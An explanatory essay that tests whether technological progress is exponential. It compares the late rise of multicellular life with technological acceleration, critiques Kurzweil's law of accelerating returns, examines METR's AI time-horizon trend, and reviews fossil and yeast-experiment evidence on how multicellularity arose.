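# Multicellular Life, Technological Acceleration, and Whether Progress Is Exponential

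## What is the comparison, and what would count as exponential?

For most of its history, life on Earth consisted of single cells. Large multicellular organisms appeared late, and animals then diversified quickly, most famously in the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms a little over half a billion years ago. Human technology has followed a similar pattern. Stone tools changed little for hundreds of thousands of years, and then farming, industry and computing followed at shorter and shorter intervals. Some forecasters place both histories on one accelerating curve and conclude that technological progress is exponential and will keep speeding up.

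In one version of the comparison, technology continues what biology began. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took this view in *Partisan Review* (2002) and gave rough durations for the stages: billions of years for the first, a few tens of millions for the Cambrian explosion, a few hundred thousand for *Homo sapiens*, and tens of thousands for the first steps in technology. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Other writers claim only that technology repeats the pattern. The biologist Tom Ray, in *A Digital Analog to the Cambrian Explosion*, likened the step from one cell to many to the step from serial computing, which performs one operation at a time, to parallel computing, which performs many at once. Gregory Rawlins's *Into the Exponential* shows how long multicellular life took to appear by compressing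 the history of the universe into a calendar year, with each day standing for about 45 million years. Life appears early in October, multicellular life in the middle of December, and the first fish two days later.

The comparison bundles three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the rest:

- Change has accelerated. This is a claim about the past, and a fairly weak one, because many different curves get steeper.
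- Change follows an exponential curve. This is a claim about shape, and it is much stricter: the quantity must grow by a constant percentage per unit of time, so that its doubling time stays fixed.
- The history of life is evidence about the future of technology. Technology could grow exponentially whatever the fossils show, and life could have accelerated for reasons that have no counterpart in a laboratory or a factory.

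Exponential growth and faster-than-exponential growth lead to very different futures, but writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity", and the one he labels "accelerating change" covers both kinds of growth.

### Four ways to grow

Let $N$ be the size of whatever is growing, and $dN/dt$ its growth speed, the amount it adds per unit of time. Four short equations cover most of the argument, and they differ in how the present size affects the speed.

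**Linear growth**, $dN/dt = c$, has no feedback. The total rises at the same speed however large it is, as when a tap fills a bath, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total rises.

In **exponential growth**, $dN/dt = kN$, every unit already present contributes the same amount of new growth, as with compound interest. The solution is $N = N_0e^{kt}$, where $N_0$ is the starting size, and the doubling time is $\ln 2/k$, or about $0.69/k$. Exponential growth accelerates in the everyday sense, since each year adds more than the year before, but its percentage rate stays constant.

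**Hyperbolic growth**, $dN/dt = kN^2$, needs a stronger feedback, in which each unit contributes more as the total grows. Growth can take this form if a larger population makes each person more productive as well as adding more people. The percentage growth rate is $kN$, so it rises with size, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date, called the finite-time singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite on that date. Sandberg compares this to the equations of gravity, whose singularities mark where the theory stops applying but do not make it invalid elsewhere.

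**Logistic growth**, $dN/dt = kN(1 - N/K)$, is exponential growth limited by a ceiling $K$. While $N$ is much smaller than $K$, the factor $1 - N/K$ is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As $N$ approaches $K$, the factor shrinks to zero and growth stops, which gives the S-curve. For a population, the food supply might set the ceiling. For knowledge, Sandberg suggests, the ceiling might be a finite stock of useful facts that get harder to find as fewer remain.

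Exponential growth requires feedback of a precise strength. Sandberg discusses a general equation for knowledge, $dX/dt = gX^{\varphi}$, in which the exponent $\varphi$ sets the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential only if $\varphi$ is exactly 1. If it is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches a singularity in finite time, and if it is between 0 and 1, the percentage growth rate declines. Some economists have insisted on the exponential case, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg finds this unconvincing, and it does seem a poor reason, because a formula can describe the present well and fail before it reaches its singularity. So if a quantity has grown at a constant percentage rate for a very long time, we need to explain why. It isn't enough to say that progress builds on itself, because that is also true of hyperbolic growth and the early part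 of an S-curve.

### Why short records cannot settle it

Suppose four quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10, each following a different equation. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 4, and the hyperbola is $20/(20 - t)$.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 2.54 | 4 |
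| 20 | 3 | 4 | 3 | infinite |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 3.6 | no meaning |

The first ten years of data barely distinguish the four curves. At year 5 their values lie between 1.33 and 1.50, and measurement errors of a few per cent would hide the gaps between neighbouring curves. The linear and logistic quantities agree at years 0, 10 and 20, so a census once a decade could not separate them until year 30. The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at year 10. Its growth accelerates until then and slows afterwards, so an observer at year 10 could correctly report steady acceleration and still be unable to predict the value at year 30.

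The same difficulty has come up with real data on AI. METR, a research organisation, tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that its bend had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They also built a model that multiplies one S-curve for basic language ability by another for trained reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

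Part of the disagreement came from how each side measured fit. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling counted equally. Ge and colleagues fitted their simple S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, so the newest and largest values dominated. They acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, and offered their curve as a plausible alternative that the data could not exclude.

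Later data count against the simple S-curve. A logistic curve bends at half its ceiling, so a bend in June 2025, when the best horizons were an hour or two, implies a ceiling of a few hours. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) gives a horizon of 719 minutes, about twelve hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from Anthropic. This doesn't confirm the strict exponential either. Lewis notes that the model was slightly above the trend and that the uncertainty is very large at the upper end of the scale.

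### Two plots that separate the curves

With a longer record, two simple plots can mostly distinguish exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth. On a log-linear plot, time runs along the bottom in ordinary units, and equal distances up the side stand for equal multiples, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, because $\log N$ rises by the same amount each year. Hyperbolic growth bends upwards, and logistic growth flattens.

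The test for hyperbolic growth is to plot $1/N$ against time. The equation $dN/dt = kN^2$ has the solution $1/N = 1/N_0 - kt$, a straight line that falls to zero on the date of the singularity. In the worked example, $1/N$ at years 0, 10 and 20 is 1, 0.5 and 0 for the hyperbola, and 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the exponential, which keeps halving without reaching zero.

Physicist Victor Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) applies both plots to estimates of world population since 10,000 BCE. The log-linear plot is roughly straight until about 3000 BCE, which is consistent with exponential growth, and then bends upwards. The plot of $1/N$ is close to straight from about 1800 to 2000, which is consistent with hyperbolic growth, and extending that line would bring it to zero in 2030. After 2000 the points rise above the line, and population growth has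 since followed neither pattern. Whether population growth is exponential therefore depends on the period being measured.

A straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes indicates a power law rather than an exponential. Milestone charts, which plot the time between major events in history against how long ago they happened, use this format.

### Exponential in what?

Both plots need a number on the vertical axis, but "progress" has no built-in numerical measure. A claim of exponential growth is about ratios, so it requires a scale with a true zero and equal units. Lewis uses temperature as an example. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree because the Celsius zero is a convention, whereas ratios make sense on the Kelvin scale because it has an absolute zero. Examination marks are even less suitable than Celsius because their units may also be unequal. A pupil with six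 marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than a pupil with four, but not 50% better, and the step from four to six need not equal the step from six to eight.

In computer chess, whether progress looks exponential depends on what is measured. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, gave programmers exponentially more computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces the history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Over that period, the computing power they used rose by 38% a year, a factor of about 100 million in total. Their playing strength rose linearly, by an average of 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players.

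The structure of the game explains much of this. If each player has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must evaluate a million. Each extra move requires ten times the computing. Thompson and colleagues found a similar relationship in weather forecasting, where ten times the computing power improves a three-day temperature forecast by about a third of a degree.

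Whether chess progress was exponential depends on the measure. Over the 62 years of chess data, computing power grew exponentially while ratings rose linearly, by 37.6 Elo points a year. The Elo scale is logarithmic, however, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning odds of ten to one. A gain of 37.6 points a year therefore multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.24 every year, so the odds also grow exponentially, doubling in a little over three years.

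Lewis makes the corresponding point about AI. The share of METR's tasks that successive models complete has risen roughly linearly, with a steeper slope since 2024, and each additional six percentage points or so corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. Treating minutes of task length as units of capability gives odd results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, so this single update would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

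Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that the horizon, measured in minutes, has grown exponentially.

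Lewis's objection is close to fatal for the claim "AI capability is growing exponentially", but it does not undermine "the time horizon doubled every seven months", which names its quantity. An exponential stays exponential when every value is off by the same factor, because the line on a log-linear plot moves up or down but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic error in METR's human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. Squaring the quantity also keeps the growth exponential but halves the doubling time, while taking its logarithm makes the growth linear. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly argues that a curve's shape carries little information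 when the score is the fraction solved of a miscellaneous set of problems, and more when the measure has natural units, such as hours or winning odds.

The evidence on cells, societies and machines uses seven main quantities, which meet this standard to different degrees. Body size, measured as mass or volume, has a true zero and equal units, but a whale's greater weight does not make it more advanced than a mouse. Population is an excellent unit if the ancient estimates are sound. Output is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces, and to compare it across centuries economists must decide, for example, how many candles equal a light bulb. Cost, meaning the price of a fixed amount of performance, suits single technologies such as computer chips. Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, is the usual economic proxy for technology, and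 economists calculate it from the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. Task length applies to AI, with the reservations above. Milestones have the weakest claim to be a unit, because counting them treats the origin of many-celled life and the invention of the computer as equal steps, and whoever draws up the list decides how many steps there were.

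## How does the argument get from cells to computers?

Writers predicted runaway technological progress before anyone tied the prediction to the history of life. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904 based on how quickly coal output doubled. By 1909 he expected a graph of the rate of progress to shoot up to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

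Later writers more often start with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The wording is Ulam's summary, and it mentions neither biology nor any particular curve. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, nevertheless credits von Neumann with the idea that human progress is exponential. That reads too much into the remark, since progress can accelerate without being exponential.

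The roboticist Hans Moravec brought biology into the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He argued that evolution speeds itself up because species that adapt quickly have an advantage over slower ones, and gave sex and death from old age as examples of traits that speed it up. Learning then let animals change their behaviour faster, and culture let humans change theirs faster still, because better communication, more wealth and more people allow more experiments.

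Moravec also explained why it helps to build on earlier products. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so designing everything at once is hopeless. A device with twelve parts, each with ten possible forms, has a trillion possible designs. A designer who can settle four subassemblies of three parts separately has only 4,000 designs to try, plus some work to fit the subassemblies together. On this account, evolution worked the same way, from atoms through proteins and cells to organs and animals. This explains well why building in stages is fast, but not why each stage should be faster than the one before.

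Multicellular animals appear on Moravec's timeline at 1.44 billion years ago, long before the Cambrian. Moravec spaced the timeline by the square root of time, so the dates down its side are the squares of evenly spaced numbers, such as 2.0 (4 billion), 1.9 (3.61 billion) and 1.2 (1.44 billion). The date for multicellular animals is therefore less precise than it looks, because it comes from their row in the drawing and isn't an independent estimate. When Moravec (1989) summarised the sequence again in *After Life*, he went straight from genes to nervous systems that learn, and then to language and machines.

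The astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, from *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), is a one-year calendar like the one Rawlins uses. City College of San Francisco's *Cosmic Calendar*, the transcript of an exhibition poster, presents it as a simple way to grasp immense spans of time. The Cambrian explosion falls in the middle of December, but the calendar includes no theory of why events crowd into the last days. Kurzweil later used this teaching aid as one of his sources of dates.

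The most direct comparison between cells and computers is in the Long Now Foundation's *The Big Picture*, an essay that *Wired* first published in 1998. It describes how cells began to exchange chemical messages and formed communities that survived or failed together. Digestive cells came to depend on skin and muscle cells, and a single string of DNA came to hold the instructions for the whole community. Humans, on this view, are repeating the process with language, telephones and computers. *The Big Picture* says "We are amoebas", unable to work out what we are creating. The first steps in the process took a billion years, brains a few hundred million, language less than a million, and the latest steps a few decades.

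Multicellular life matters much less to Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) summarises the main steps of evolution as cells, then DNA, then a thinking species with thumbs. He uses the Cambrian explosion as one entry in his list of shrinking intervals and as an example of feedback, because basic animal body plans, once set, allowed organs such as the brain to evolve rapidly. The six "epochs" of his 2005 book also go straight from DNA to brains. The book's "Countdown to Singularity" chart includes multicellular organisms, but they share a single point with eukaryotic cells, the larger cells that have a nucleus.

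### Kurzweil's premises

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has four main premises:

1. Evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next.
2. As a result, the rate of progress rises exponentially.
3. Technology is also an evolutionary process, and it continues biological evolution.
4. Each particular method follows an S-curve. When one is exhausted another replaces it, and the chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential.

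The first premise, which is about mechanism, is easy to confirm for computers because engineers use them to design the next generation. It is harder to confirm for body plans, because brains could have come after fixed body plans without evolving any faster because of them.

The second premise is a generalisation from dates, although Kurzweil presents it as a consequence of the first. Sandberg's growth equation shows that feedback alone doesn't guarantee exponential growth, so the premise's main support is the list of shrinking intervals, which ends with a few years for the World Wide Web.

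In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil says that "order" is growing, and he defines order as how well information fits a purpose, which in biology is survival. A simpler solution can have more order than a complicated one, so neither the amount of information nor its complexity measures order. He later wrote that his milestone charts show order and complexity growing exponentially. But the charts plot the time between events, and he gives no unit for comparing the order of a cell with that of a computer.

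The third premise is that technology grew out of biology and continues the same acceleration. The first part is a fact, since evolution produced humans and humans produced technology. The second is a generalisation, and whether it holds again depends on dates. Kurzweil argues that the two histories join smoothly, because the first technologies developed only slightly faster than *Homo sapiens* had evolved.

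The fourth premise has a plausible economic mechanism. As a method nears its limit, companies put more money into possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in a small market. Kurzweil's example is the transistor, which was already used in portable radios by about 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes.

But a chain of S-curves is not automatically exponential. Suppose a new method arrives every ten years. The chain is exponential if each method is ten times better than the last, but linear if each adds the same fixed amount. If the gains stay tenfold but each method takes twice as long to arrive as the one before, the percentage growth rate falls. The premise therefore requires new methods to arrive at regular intervals and improve by a steady multiple, and only data on particular technologies can show whether they do.

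### Exponential or double exponential?

In the same passage, Kurzweil claims both exponential growth and "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. These are different curves, because in double exponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking.

A small model in the 2001 essay shows where each comes from. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and $V$ the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, $V = C_1W$, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, $dW/dt = C_2V$. Together these give

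$$\frac{dW}{dt} = C_1C_2W,$$

which is exponential growth. The result depends entirely on the first assumption. If power rose with the square root of knowledge, $W$ would grow only as the square of time, and if it rose with the square of knowledge, growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil calls proportionality conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects.

He then adds a second feedback. As computers improve, people spend more on them, and he assumes that this spending, $N$, grows exponentially as $N_0e^{at}$. Knowledge now grows in proportion to $NV$:

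$$\frac{dW}{dt} = C_1C_2N_0e^{at}W, \qquad \ln W = \text{constant} + \frac{C_1C_2N_0}{a}e^{at}.$$

The logarithm of $W$ is exponential, so this is a double exponential. The solution Kurzweil printed, $C_a(C_b^{C_ct})^{C_dt}$, is not a double exponential, because it simplifies to a constant raised to the power $t^2$ and its growth rate rises linearly. This error doesn't damage his case, since the correct solution gives the double exponential he wanted. The assumption about spending is a bigger weakness, because computer budgets cannot outgrow the whole economy for ever. If they levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

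Neither version reaches infinity on a definite date. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and only look vertical to people living through them, so his Singularity is not a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense. He also says that technology advances "(at least) exponentially", which makes the claim easier to defend and harder to test, because both a straight line and one that bends upwards on a log-linear plot would support it.

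### The arithmetic of 20,000 years

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. He bases this on the claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and also concludes from it that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years.

If the rate starts at 1 and doubles smoothly every ten years, it reaches $2^{t/10}$ after $t$ years. Adding up the progress made along the way gives

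$$\int_0^t 2^{s/10}\,ds = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/10} - 1\right) \approx 14.4\left(2^{t/10} - 1\right).$$

This comes to 67 years of progress in 25 calendar years, and about 14,800 years of progress in a century. A hundred years of progress would take about 30 calendar years.

| Period | Kurzweil's figure, in years of progress | Smooth doubling every ten years | Doubling in ten-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|
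| First 25 years | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Twenty-first century | about 20,000 | 14,800 | 20,460 |
| Twentieth century | about 20 | 14 | 20 |

If growth is smooth, the larger figures for the future require a doubling time that is shorter than ten years or shrinks below it. Kurzweil says that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but a shrinking doubling time cannot explain both figures. To fit 100 years of progress into 25, the doubling time would have to be about 7.4 years throughout, or start higher and fall below that. Either way, the whole century would bring more than 120,000 years of progress.

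A simpler explanation that fits all three figures is that the calculation applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. For the first 25 years, this gives $10 \times 2 + 10 \times 4 + 5 \times 8 = 100$. The last column of the table uses this method. It overstates progress because the rate is lower until the end of each decade.

The 2005 book gives figures that conflict with the 25-year claim. Kurzweil expects twenty years of progress in the fourteen years after 2000, and another twenty in the next seven. That makes 40 years of progress by 2021, so the other 60 of the claimed 100 would have to happen in the four years to 2025. Progress in those years would have to average fifteen times its 2000 rate, but doubling every decade would bring it to only four to six times that rate.

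These errors hardly affect the forecast, because under either method of calculation the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, which agrees with Kurzweil's "about one thousand times". The forecast depends far more on his premises that the rate of progress is the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes of basic method, and that the time each shift takes halves every decade. A shift that took five years in 2001 would then take less than two days in 2101. Kurzweil accepts that unaided humans could not keep up and expects machine intelligence to continue the trend, so his forecast for the later part of the century is largely a forecast about AI.

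### What biology contributes

Some of these arguments use the history of life as an earlier example of the same kind of process. Kurzweil does this when he says exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process. Even if life did accelerate, and the reason also applies to technology, two cases would be weak evidence for a law about all evolutionary processes.

Biology can also serve as an earlier part of one long process that is still running, as it does in Moravec's sequence and on Kurzweil's charts. This version of the argument needs no analogy, but it does need a quantity that means the same thing for cells and for computers. Kurzweil treats technology both as a second evolutionary process and as the continuation of the first. He can't count the evidence twice, because if technology is the latest part of a single process, it isn't an independent example of the law.

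Other writers use the history of life only as an illustration. In a 1993 passage that Kurzweil reprints, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected rapid progress because greater-than-human intelligence would create still more intelligent successors. That argument doesn't depend on the fossil record showing acceleration. Vinge called the evolutionary past his best analogy, arguing that natural selection works through trials in the world, while people can run trials in their heads thousands of times faster.

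### A restatement and a criticism

A recent version of the comparison relies on biological mechanisms instead of dates. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) likens current machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined natural selection to genetics. Biologists have since added evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in the way organisms grow produce new forms. Erden thinks AI needs a similar addition, and that it would make a technological singularity "a grounded prospect".

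One fault Erden finds in current AI bears on Kurzweil's first premise. When engineers train a neural network on one task and then on another, its performance on the first drops sharply. The same network can learn both tasks if it trains on them together, so the cause isn't a lack of capacity. A system that overwrites its old knowledge is a poor example of each stage building on the last. Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden considers this impractical for a machine that meets millions of different situations in its working life. The objection is weaker against the whole field than against a single network, because developers keep their data, code and published methods, and can train each new model on what earlier ones learned from.

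Fisher and Severini object to the law itself. They think Kurzweil turned a trend in computer hardware into a goal built into the universe. One of their citations is unfair. They report that he calls the spread of order the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change, but on the page they cite, he says only that he has tried to understand the meaning and purpose of the upheaval he has witnessed. Their charge is still right, because elsewhere in the book he says that intelligence will fill the universe and calls this the universe's destiny.

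Fisher and Severini also doubt that any single curve can describe all of history. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential, and Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about when the curve will level off. Fisher and Severini point out that an S-curve can mislead too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he didn't present this as a strictly scientific forecast. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

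A defender of Kurzweil can drop the claim that progress is destined and still argue that technology speeds up its own development. Better computers help engineers design better computers whether or not the universe has a goal, just as natural selection works without one. Fisher and Severini allow for this position, which they call "weak" because it treats a radical transformation as likely instead of inevitable. The law then becomes a forecast, not a guarantee, that new methods will keep arriving in time, and its support has to come from the historical record. Fisher and Severini doubt that science can settle where technology is heading. The past is easier to study, because fossils can be dated and measured, and curves can be fitted to population and price figures.

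## How did multicellular life arise, and how long did it take?

Multicellular life can be simple or complex. In simple multicellular organisms, such as threads of near-identical algal cells, the cells stick together but exchange few signals and mostly do the same work. In complex ones, such as whales, cells signal to one another much more and form distinct tissues. The two kinds became common in the sea roughly a billion years apart, so anyone who gives multicellular life a single date on an accelerating curve has to choose which kind to date.

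### From cells to organisms

Multicellularity is a standard example of a major evolutionary transition, in which entities that once reproduced independently come to reproduce as parts of a larger individual. The first step is to form a group. Cells can stay attached after they divide, or separate cells can gather and stick together, as some slime moulds do when they starve.

How a group forms affects how much its members compete. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, point out that cells which stay attached after division are genetically almost identical, so what benefits the group also benefits each cell's genes. When separate cells gather into a group, they may come from different lineages, and one lineage can then gain by contributing less to the group while still being protected by it.

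Next, the group has to reproduce. Natural selection can favour some clusters over others only if clusters produce new clusters that resemble them. At first this needs no special machinery, because a cluster can grow until it breaks into pieces that grow in turn. Selection then acts on traits that a single cell doesn't have, such as the size at which a cluster breaks.

Later, cells specialise and some give up reproduction. In an animal, only eggs and sperm carry genes into the next generation, while skin cells die with the body. A rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton gives the condition for such a sacrifice to spread:

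$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the reproduction a cell gives up, $b$ is the extra reproduction that others gain, and $r$ is how closely related they are. In a cluster of identical cells $r$ is 1, so the sacrifice pays whenever the others gain more than the cell loses. Among unrelated cells $r$ is 0 and it never pays.

Identical cells diverge as they mutate, however, and some mutants divide at the expense of the body, as in cancer. Many animals limit the damage by starting each generation from a single cell. All the cells of the new body then begin with the same genome, and an inherited mutation that harms cooperation affects the whole body, so selection can remove it.

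### Many origins, few of them complex

Biologists often say that multicellularity has arisen independently at least 25 times. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on the subject, by Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron, traces this number to a 2004 analysis that used an evolutionary tree published in 2003. Biologists make such a count by marking the multicellular groups on the tree and finding the fewest separate origins that would explain the pattern. If a group is multicellular but its nearest relatives on the tree are single-celled, it probably became multicellular independently.

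A count like this is limited by the resolution of the evolutionary tree it is based on, and it tends to miss origins whose descendants died out. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron think the true number is far higher, because more recent work finds at least 25 origins in the green algae alone.

Complex multicellularity is much rarer. Miao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China*, put the number of origins at six or seven, all among eukaryotes. This count also depends on whether origins that use the same sets of genes are counted separately. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron cite a study that finds eight to eleven such origins in fungi alone.

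Simple multicellularity arises so often partly because single cells already have much of what it requires. Many of the genes that animals use to stick cells together, control development and suppress cancer are older than animals. Choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, are single-celled, but some species form sheets or hollow balls of cells. This fits Kurzweil's premise that each stage supplies tools for the next.

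Bacteria formed multicellular groups some 600 million to a billion years before eukaryotes did, but never evolved large bodies with many tissues. This is a problem for the idea that such bodies evolve quickly once cells form groups. Some biologists suspect that eukaryotes could evolve them because they have more elaborate control of their genes, but Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron say that no explanation is widely accepted.

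### What the fossils show

| Approximate age, in millions of years | Fossils or organisms |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,600 | Multicellular bacteria, probably including filaments of cyanobacteria |
| 1,635 | *Qingshania*, threads of large cells from North China |
| 1,600 | Probable red algae from central India |
| 1,560 | Gaoyuzhuang fossils from North China, up to 30 cm long |
| 1,480 to 550 | *Horodyskia*, strings of beads found on several continents |
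| 1,050 and 950 | *Bangiomorpha*, a red alga, and *Proterocladus*, a green alga |
| 635 to 541 | Large organisms become widespread in the Ediacaran period |
| From about 540 | Animals diversify in the Cambrian |

The first date, 2.6 billion years ago for multicellular bacteria, is the least secure. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Libby and colleagues, 2021) gives it as the earliest likely date, not a firm age.

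*Qingshania* is much better dated. Miao and colleagues extracted 278 specimens from shale by dissolving it in acid. A layer of volcanic ash about 40 metres above them is 1,634.8 ± 6.9 million years old, so the fossils must be at least about that old. It is harder to tell whether they are eukaryotes, because many bacteria also grow as threads. Miao and colleagues point to the size of the cells, up to 190 micrometres across, and to small round bodies inside four of the specimens that look like spores. The fossils also differ chemically from cyanobacteria in the same rock. The chemistry alone could not identify them, but together with the size and the apparent spores it makes a good case that they are eukaryotes.

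The Indian fossils are more contentious. Bengtson, Sallstedt and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional preservation of cellular and subcellular structures*, used X-ray scans to look inside them. In one species, each cell in a row contains a disc that resembles a pyrenoid, a structure that algae use in photosynthesis. If Bengtson and colleagues are right, these are red algae some 400 million years older than any that palaeontologists had previously accepted.

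Earlier researchers had identified similar fossils from the same rocks as Cambrian, which would make them about a billion years younger. Bengtson and colleagues think lead dating of the rock has settled the question of age, but Miao and colleagues accept the fossils only if their position in the rock has been interpreted correctly.

The Gaoyuzhuang fossils show that large size evolved early too. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Decimetre-scale multicellular eukaryotes*, measured 167 flattened specimens, of which 53 had regular shapes. Their outlines are too consistent for them to be scraps of bacterial mat torn up by currents, which can look like organisms. The same rock contains fragments of tightly packed cells. Zhu and colleagues could not prove that these came from the large fossils, though they found no other likely source. The organisms were thin and probably photosynthetic, and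 their fossils show at most limited cell specialisation.

About a billion years separate these fossils from abundant large animals, and *Horodyskia* lived through most of that time. *Tonian carbonaceous compressions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes specimens that link the oldest examples to the youngest, and concludes that the organism's form hardly changed in more than 900 million years. It was probably a colony of giant cells, each with many nuclei.

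Part of the gap may be due to poor preservation, which Zhu and colleagues think explains why large organisms are rare in rocks older than the Ediacaran. They also consider the period's popular name, the "boring billion", misleading. Their explanation is plausible for thin seaweeds, but much less plausible for a billion years of abundant, complex animals, and none of these finds is an animal.

Still older candidates include centimetre-scale structures from Gabon, about 2.1 billion years old, but palaeontologists disagree about whether organisms made them. Even without these, the choice of fossil greatly affects the timeline. On Rawlins's one-year calendar, using *Qingshania* would move the arrival of multicellular life from the middle of December to late November.

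### Clusters in weeks

Experiments can show how quickly the first step could happen, although fossils can't show how long it took. Ratcliff and colleagues grew ten populations of brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, in shaken tubes of liquid food. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the lowest hundredth of the liquid to fresh tubes. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so yeast that formed clusters was more likely to survive. After a week, they replaced the wait with a ten-second spin in a centrifuge.

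By the sixtieth transfer, branching clusters called "snowflakes" dominated all ten populations. They were 34% fitter than single cells under these conditions. Without the settling step, they appeared to be about 10% less fit, though that result was statistically weaker. The clusters grew by cell division. When the researchers separated snowflakes into single cells, each cell grew into a new snowflake without joining others.

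Ratcliff and colleagues then tested whether selection was acting on whole clusters. They took one snowflake population and gave its descendants 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle each day. After 35 transfers, the yeast given only five minutes sank about 20% faster than the others. Their clusters were also more than twice as large at reproduction as their ancestor's, because they delayed breaking up. This delay is a change in the cluster's life cycle that has no equivalent in a single cell.

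A simple division of labour also evolved. Some cells in the later snowflakes died early, which created weak points where branches could break off. Offspring shrank from 40% to less than 20% of their parent's size, so a large cluster could produce more of them. To check that cell death was a cause of the change, the researchers used acetate to induce it in an early strain, and its offspring became smaller too. The dying cells never made up more than about 2% of an evolved strain, so this division of labour was far more limited than the one between body and reproductive cells in animals.

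The genetics help explain the speed. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, snowflake clusters can evolve in as little as seven days, and losing the function of a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to form them. Cells need this gene to separate after division. Each branch that breaks off descends from one cell, so the clusters also have the protection of a single-cell stage without having to evolve it.

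Like brewer's yeast, the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis* can quickly evolve multicellular clusters. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, clusters evolved in all ten dairy yeast populations within about 70 generations. Wang, Driscoll and Travisano (2024), in *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution in two budding yeast species*, found that mutations in *ACE2* or one other gene were responsible in both species, although the two had been evolving separately for more than 100 million years. But when *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* compared the species side by side, clusters appeared in every dairy yeast population after 7 days but not until day 19 in brewer's yeast.

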